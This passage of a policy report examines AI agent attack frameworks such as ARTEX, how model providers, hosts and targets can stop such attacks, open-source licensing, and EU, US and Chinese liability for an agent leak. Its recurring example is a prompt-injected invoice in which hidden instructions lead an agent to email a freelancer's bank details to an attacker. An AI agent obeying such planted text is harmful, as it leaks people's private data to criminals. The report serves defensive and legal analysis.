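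5. Ask how easily defenders can adapt. They can run similar frameworks against their own systems and automate their responses, but a small firm may have nobody to do either.
6. State the uncertainties. Nobody has published a count of ARTEX attacks, or of how many would have happened anyway.

The answer depends heavily on which alternative is used for comparison. According to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026), the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre found in a laboratory test that ARTEX could take over an outdated server in 35 minutes for €2. Suppose one attack in fifty on small firms succeeds and brings in €1,000, so that each attempt brings in €20 on average. A skilled criminal who values a day's work at €400 won't spend a day on each attempt. At €2 each, the attempts are profitable, and the firm with the invoice agent becomes worth attacking.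 Compared with human labour, ARTEX adds a lot of risk.

But criminals can also use PentAGI, or ask a coding agent to build something similar. If another framework could do the same job for €3, ARTEX would save them only €1 per attempt. ARTEX isn't clearly faster either. Anthropic describes criminals who used Claude with their own tools to get from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud account in roughly three hours. The targets were different, so this is a weak comparison, but it suggests that much of the speed comes from the model.

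ARTEX probably matters most to people who couldn't have set up such a system themselves. Its marginal risk is probably substantial compared with the tools of 2023 but much smaller compared with the other frameworks available now. Free frameworks together add more risk than any one of them, because removing one leaves the others. A better estimate would require giving similar attackers the same model with and without ARTEX and comparing how well they do against defended systems. No such experiment appears to be public.

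Incident counts can't fill this gap. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 177 reported attacks involving AI from January to mid-November 2026. In 79 of them (45%), AI carried out attack work with some autonomy, up from 13 of 80 (16%) in 2025. The database includes only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote about, and growing interest in the subject may explain part of the rise. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that CISA declined to say how many federal agencies had been affected. It is also easy to blame ARTEX for too much. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, points out that officials did not link it to the November outages that affected Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several banks.

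### Who can still stop an attack

| Who can act | What they can do | If the attacker uses a commercial model | If everything runs on the attacker's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Refuse requests and ban accounts | Yes, though stolen keys can delay this | No |
| Cloud or model host | Shut down machines and refuse more capacity | Yes | No |
| Code host or registry | Remove the framework | Only before the attacker downloads it | Only before the attacker downloads it |
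| Services the agent contacts | Block logins, cancel passwords and isolate machines | Yes | Yes |

A model provider can see an attack while the attacker is still preparing it. But the French-speaking activist spent a month using AI access keys stolen from other customers, so the traffic looked like theirs. A provider also can't see what people do with its competitors' models. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, notes that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models for this reason.

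Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where people can run an open-weight model: their own computers, a general cloud service, or a company that specialises in hosting models. The model's developer sees none of this use by default. A specialised host at least knows which models its customers run, and could agree with the developer to watch for misuse. Capable models need expensive hardware, so many attackers will rent or steal it. SecurityBrief reports a case in which an intruder in a victim's cloud account asked for more graphics processors to run AI, the kind of request that gives the cloud company a chance to notice.

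Removing a framework from its official site does little to stop its spread once it is popular. ARTEX's developer, known as Autumn-27, took it off GitHub on 8 October, condemned the attacks and stopped updating it. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, spoke to several people who were still distributing copies. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. Some pages belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, and the publicity may have attracted new users.

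CyberStrikeAI followed a similar course. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought it in late September and withdrew the open version two months later. By then it had more than 1,300 forks, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), and independent copies are still available. Withdrawal stops official improvements, which should make the tool less useful over time. But honest testers lose those improvements too, and they have more reason than criminals to avoid an unofficial copy that might contain malware.

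When everything else runs locally, the services under attack are the only remaining point of control. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) recommends that systems automatically cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected machines, with people reviewing the decision afterwards. ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic, but a security team that takes four hours to respond can't stop a three-hour attack. The FBI also advises that any AI tool that reads outside material, including suppliers' invoices, should be unable to make payments or change records without human approval. For the invoice agent, that means keeping the step where a person clicks to approve each ledger entry.

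### Cal.com closes its code

Attackers can also use AI to search open-source software for flaws. Cal.com, which makes meeting-scheduling software, gave this as its reason for closing its main code after five years as open source. Pumfleet (2026), in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, argues that finding flaws used to take a skilled person a lot of time, whereas AI can now search a whole codebase systematically. He compares publishing code to "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". He adds that start-ups now sell AI tools for this, but each tool finds different flaws, so it is hard to establish what is secure. Cal.com still offers an open version for hobbyists, Cal.diy, but has rewritten the login and data-handling parts of its commercial product. Pumfleet hopes the company can return to open source one day.

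The chief executive of Hex Security supported the decision. Claw Times quotes his estimate that open-source applications are 5 to 10 times easier to exploit than closed ones. Discourse, which makes open-source forum software, disagreed. According to besthub.dev, it replied that AI can also attack compiled programs, and online services whose code it can't see.

Anthropic's report supports Discourse's argument about compiled programs. The Chinese-speaking group used AI to take apart the closed software inside network devices, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month. The group first had to decrypt and unpack the software, so secrecy made the work harder but didn't prevent it.

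Openness lets outsiders find and repair flaws. It's FOSS cites Heartbleed and Log4Shell, two severe flaws that outside researchers discovered in public code. But Heartbleed had been in the code for about two years before it was found, and Log4Shell for about eight. AI may shorten such delays, as it has helped curl's maintainers fix hundreds of bugs. Openness also helps safety researchers. Several of the studies described earlier ran OpenClaw with different models and settings without needing anyone's permission.

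A company can run the same AI tools on its code whether or not the code is public, so the security benefit of publishing depends on how much outsiders add. Suppose attackers can find 50 flaws in a program if its code is public and 20 if it is closed. With public code, the company and outside researchers fix 90% of the 50 before attackers find them, which leaves 5 for attackers to use. With closed code, the company works alone. If it fixes 70% of the 20 in time, 6 are left, and closing the code has made things slightly worse. If it fixes 80%, 4 are left, and closing the code has helped. A company with a good security team and few outside contributors therefore has the best case for keeping its code closed.

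That case is also stronger for Cal.com than for an agent framework. Cal.com runs its commercial product on its own servers, so attackers can test the service but can't normally download the program. People install a framework on their own machines, and a Python package usually contains readable code. Developers could hide that code only by turning the framework into a hosted service, and users would then have to trust the developers with their mailboxes and passwords. Closing the code also wouldn't affect the copies people already have.

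### Can a licence forbid harmful use?

CyberStrikeAI's page told people to use it only on systems they owned or had permission to test. The Hacker News concludes that this did little to stop attackers. Putting the same rule in the licence would probably not have changed much. Kapoor and colleagues consider restrictions on the use of open models hard to enforce and easy for malicious people to ignore. Someone who breaks into a bank already risks prison, so the threat of a copyright claim adds little. To sue, the copyright owner would also have to identify the attacker.

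A restriction has more effect on people who distribute the software openly. Any open-source licence lets others keep sharing copies, so the owner of a framework can't later demand their removal. A more restrictive licence could let the owner withdraw that permission and ask GitHub to take copies down. This would work only on sites that respond to such requests, and it would also let the owner remove harmless forks.

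A framework whose licence restricts its use would no longer be open source in the usual sense, because the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition, doesn't accept licences that limit what people may use software for. Vague restrictions would also discourage honest users. A ban on "harmful" use might leave a security tester unsure whether an authorised attack was allowed, and a developer who combined four frameworks might have to satisfy four different definitions of harm. A narrow condition, such as a ban on selling the framework as a surveillance product, would be easier to enforce, because a company that sells openly can be identified and has customers and money to lose.

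## Who is responsible in law

An open-source licence usually disclaims all warranties and liability. The disclaimer can protect the authors from claims by people who use the code, but it doesn't bind someone whose data leaks from an agent they never installed.

Suppose a volunteer in Europe publishes an agent framework for free. A company rewrites its approval checks and sells the result as an invoice agent, which a small firm installs on its own computer. An attacker sends the firm an invoice with hidden instructions, and the agent emails him the address and bank details of a freelance translator. Three EU laws matter most here:

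| | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | No duties | Not liable | No duties, since she never handles the data |
| Company | Must build the agent securely, fix it and report attacks | Liable for some kinds of damage, but not for a leak as such | Duties only if it handles the data, for example by hosting the agent |
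| Small firm | No duties as an ordinary user | Not liable as an ordinary user | Must protect the data, report the leak and compensate the translator |

### Who pays for the leak

The translator's best claim is against the small firm. Under the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, the firm is the "controller" because it decided why and how to use his details. It must normally report a leak to the authorities within 72 hours, and must tell him if the leak puts him at high risk. It also owes him compensation for any damage unless it can prove it was in no way responsible. The EU's highest court held in 2023 that fear of misuse can count as damage, and that an attack by outsiders doesn't automatically excuse the controller.

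The company would have security duties of its own if it hosted the agent. If it only sold software that runs on the firm's computer, it normally owes the translator nothing under the GDPR. The translator's claim is therefore against the firm, which probably knows least about how the agent works. The firm can try to recover the money from the company, but that depends on their contract.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives the translator little help. It treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it online, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. But it covers only death or injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that nobody uses for work. Leaks, privacy breaches and purely financial losses don't count by themselves. If someone ran the same agent at home and it wiped their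 family photos, the company might have to pay to recover them. The translator could probably use the directive only if the leak led to damage it covers, such as medically recognised psychological harm.

Where the Product Liability Directive does apply, sellers are liable for defects in free components that they build into their products, but a volunteer who supplied the component outside any commercial activity is not. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and then markets it counts as the manufacturer. It can't exclude this liability in its contract terms, or reduce it because an attacker also contributed to the damage. If the injured person was partly at fault, for example by turning off approval prompts, a court may reduce the compensation.

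It is less clear how the directive applies to frameworks. Its preamble excludes "the mere source code of software", which it treats as information, and Python frameworks are usually distributed as readable source code. A court would probably still treat an installable package as software, because people run it rather than just read it.

The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, but each country must write it into national law, and many are late. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, reported in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished doing so. Twelve more countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress. Victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on its old rules for now.

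### What the company has to do beforehand

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and connected devices. Public authorities enforce it, with fines for manufacturers of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The main duties start on 11 December 2027. From then on, the company will have to:

- assess the risks, and sell the agent with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities;
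- check the components it takes from others, including free ones;
- handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter;
- report any vulnerability it finds in a component to the people who maintain it, and share its fix if it has written one.

The last duty limits one kind of free riding. A company that sells a product in Europe based on its private fork of OpenClaw will have to share its security fixes with the maintainers, although they will still have to review them.

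The five-year rule could also help fund framework maintenance. Microsoft promised Semantic Kernel's users only one year of fixes after the framework's successor was ready. A company that sells an agent built on such a framework may owe its own customers several more years of fixes, so it would have to maintain the old code itself, pay someone else to do it, or move its customers to a new version.

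The rule on known vulnerabilities is awkward for agents, because prompt injection is well known and nobody can rule it out. The Act's definition of a vulnerability is arguably broad enough to include it. The European Commission published non-binding guidance in July. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, a manufacturer that can't adequately address a risk may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For the invoice agent, that could mean requiring a person to approve every outgoing email. Such changes will probably do more for safety than the paperwork does, if regulators insist on them.

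An update can count as a substantial modification if it adds a feature that changes what the product is for, and the manufacturer then has to assess the product again. Letting the invoice agent make payments would probably qualify. An ordinary security fix normally doesn't. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed revisions that make routine fixes less likely to bring heavy compliance work.

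Part of the Cyber Resilience Act is already in force. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and send more detail within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to severe incidents, which include the insertion of malicious code. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, but the Act sets no fixed deadline for this.

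The October attack on LiteLLM and the November attack on Microsoft Agent Framework both happened after these duties began. Microsoft made a public statement eight days after the malicious releases, but it may have told the authorities and some users sooner. It also isn't clear that the law treats Microsoft as the manufacturer of a framework it gives away.

The company could avoid most of the Act by keeping the agent on its own servers. Orrick explains that software that users only access remotely usually falls outside the Act. Larger cloud companies must follow a separate EU cybersecurity law. But a small one that hosts agents for hundreds of customers may have fewer security duties than if it sold them the same program to install.

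### When free software becomes commercial

The volunteer has no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act because she doesn't supply her framework as part of a business. That could change if she starts taking money. Based on Orrick's summary of the guidance, the main cases are:

| What she does | Does the framework become a commercial product? |
|---|---|
| Adds a donation link | No, even if donations exceed her costs |
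| Gives access or important features only to donors | Probably, because the donation works as a price |
| Sells optional support or training separately | No |
| Sells a paid version alongside the free one | The paid version does, the free one doesn't |
| Uses the free software to sell something else | It can |
| Requires personal data for advertising | Yes |

The guidance is more lenient about donations than the Act's preamble, which lists donations above costs as a possible sign of commercial activity. The preamble also exempts donations accepted without intent to make a profit, so the two can be reconciled, but a court could still take a stricter view than the Commission.

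The hardest question for the big frameworks is whether a company uses free software to sell something else. OpenAI's free Agents SDK helps sell access to its models, and LangChain's free framework may bring customers to LangSmith. If that is enough to make the frameworks commercial products, both companies have all the duties of a manufacturer. They could argue that people can use the frameworks without buying anything from them. LangChain's argument seems stronger if developers rarely need LangSmith, but the text could be read either way.

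### Are the foundations stewards?

The Act has a lighter set of rules for an "open-source software steward", a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular free software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. A steward must write a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. If it helps develop the software, it must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. If it provides the computer systems used for development, it must report severe incidents that affect them. Authorities can't impose administrative fines on stewards.

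The OpenClaw Foundation very probably qualifies. It is a charity set up to support one project, it employs engineers, and companies such as NVIDIA and Microsoft build products on OpenClaw. Donations from OpenAI don't make it a manufacturer, because that status depends under the Act on how an organisation supplies its software, not on who financed it. A non-profit also avoids that status if it spends all its earnings after costs on its non-profit goals. The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities should apply to the foundation because its engineers work on the code.

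The Agentic AI Foundation is probably not a steward, because it is a fund inside the Linux Foundation and apparently not a separate legal person. LF Energy's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects*, written for the Linux Foundation's energy projects, says that the legal entities hosting those projects will act as their stewards and file the reports. If the same arrangement covers agent projects, a Linux Foundation company is the steward of MCP's software and goose. AGENTS.md may not need a steward, since it is a format and not a program.

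It isn't settled when the stewards' reporting duties begin. LF Energy treats them as binding from September 2026. But only the article on manufacturers' reports applies from that date, and the article that extends those reports to stewards takes effect in December 2027 with most of the Act. *The CRA Stewards One Pager*, a checklist from the industry group OpenSSF, also describes the September date as a deadline for manufacturers. Reporting early is safer for a foundation and gives users some protection in the meantime.

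### The AI Act's exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless the Act classes them as high-risk, they involve a prohibited practice, or they fall under its transparency rules. An ordinary invoice agent isn't high-risk, but a version the company sold for ranking job applicants generally would be, and the framework's free licence wouldn't exempt the company. The transparency rules require that people can tell when they are dealing with an AI system, so they also apply to a free agent that chats with suppliers.

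A framework without a model may not count as an AI system under the AI Act. The Act requires suppliers of tools for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and help they will provide, but it exempts people who publish such tools under an open licence. The company therefore can't use the Act to make the volunteer answer its questions about her code.

The translator gets no compensation from the AI Act, which works mainly through duties and fines. The Commission proposed a separate law on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

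### The United States and China

In the United States, the volunteer's licence protects her well against claims from the company and the firm, though many states limit disclaimers for gross negligence. The translator never accepted the licence, so it can't block his claim. But to win a negligence case against her, he would have to show that she owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm that courts compensate. American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. His claim against the company or the firm is stronger, because they decided to give the agent access to his details.

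The contract between the company and the firm largely determines which of them bears the cost. Software sellers often limit their liability to a year's fees. If the agent costs $50 a month and the leak costs the firm $40,000, the firm could recover only $600 under such a clause.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, began work on agents in early 2026 by asking for evidence on how to secure them. It then launched an agent standards initiative that supports open protocols and security research. In a related paper, NIST asked how organisations should identify agents, limit their authority and keep records of their actions. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, but a court could treat a widely accepted one as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

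Chinese authorities have aimed their official warnings about OpenClaw at the people who run its agents. The warnings don't make OpenClaw's developers liable for what users do with it. In February 2026, China's industry ministry warned that badly configured OpenClaw agents were at risk of attacks and leaks, and told organisations to check whether theirs were exposed to the internet and to tighten access. In March, news agencies reported that the authorities had warned government agencies and state-owned companies against installing OpenClaw on office computers. Some local governments were meanwhile offering subsidies to businesses that built on it.

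### Should duties follow the money?

Making volunteers liable could end a lot of projects. The volunteer earns nothing from her framework and doesn't choose who uses it. If she could face a claim for every agent built on it, she would be sensible to take it down. Copies would stay in circulation with nobody to fix them. But if nobody is liable, the translator has no remedy, and a company that sells a careless product can blame the free code inside it.

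The EU mostly places legal duties on those who sell or deploy the software. Open-source foundations helped bring this about. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act* reports that Mike Milinkovich, head of the Eclipse Foundation, was generally pleased with the final Act and its steward category.

The economic argument for this approach is good. Suppose the company has 500 customers, and each year 1% of them suffer a leak that causes €20,000 of harm, or €100,000 in total. For €50,000 a year, the company could use a separate agent, with no access to email, to read the invoices, which would prevent three-quarters of the harm. If the company has to pay for leaks, it will spend the €50,000 to save €75,000, but otherwise it may well keep the money. The volunteer has no income from those 500 customers, so the same liability would give her a reason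 to quit, even if she could write the fix more cheaply.

The approach works less well for shared dependencies. A volunteer working alone can't be a steward, because the Cyber Resilience Act reserves that role for organisations. If she maintains a library that 1,000 sellers use, each seller has to check it, but nobody has to improve the library itself. If each check took two days, the sellers would spend 2,000 working days in total, while one thorough review might take 20. The Act allows the Commission to set up voluntary programmes in which users or sellers could pay for a single assessment that everyone can rely on. That would suit agent frameworks, provided someone repeated the assessment often enough to keep up with new releases.

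Skills are another gap in the law. The law firm BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations for Open Source Software* quotes the Act's definition of software as the part of a system "which consists of computer code". A skill written entirely in English, as many on ClawHub are, doesn't clearly fit that definition, although an agent may follow it as readily as a program. ClawHub doesn't become the seller of software merely by hosting it on an open repository. Someone who writes a dishonest skill may well profit from it, but a duty to pay is of little use if nobody can find them.

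Sometimes there is no seller. If someone runs the official version of OpenClaw at home and it sends a neighbour's medical records to a stranger, the user is the only obvious person to sue. The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal activities, and the user may not be able to pay a claim under ordinary negligence law. Compulsory insurance would help the neighbour, but it would be hard to enforce for free software that anyone can download.

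Where a business does deploy the agent, its duties should match what it can control. The small firm can limit the agent's access, install updates and leave the approval prompts on, but it can't inspect the company's changes to the framework. The company should bear the cost of faults in those changes, and it shouldn't be able to pass that cost back to the firm by contract. The Product Liability Directive already stops companies from using such clauses against injured people, but it doesn't protect business customers or cover the leak in this example.
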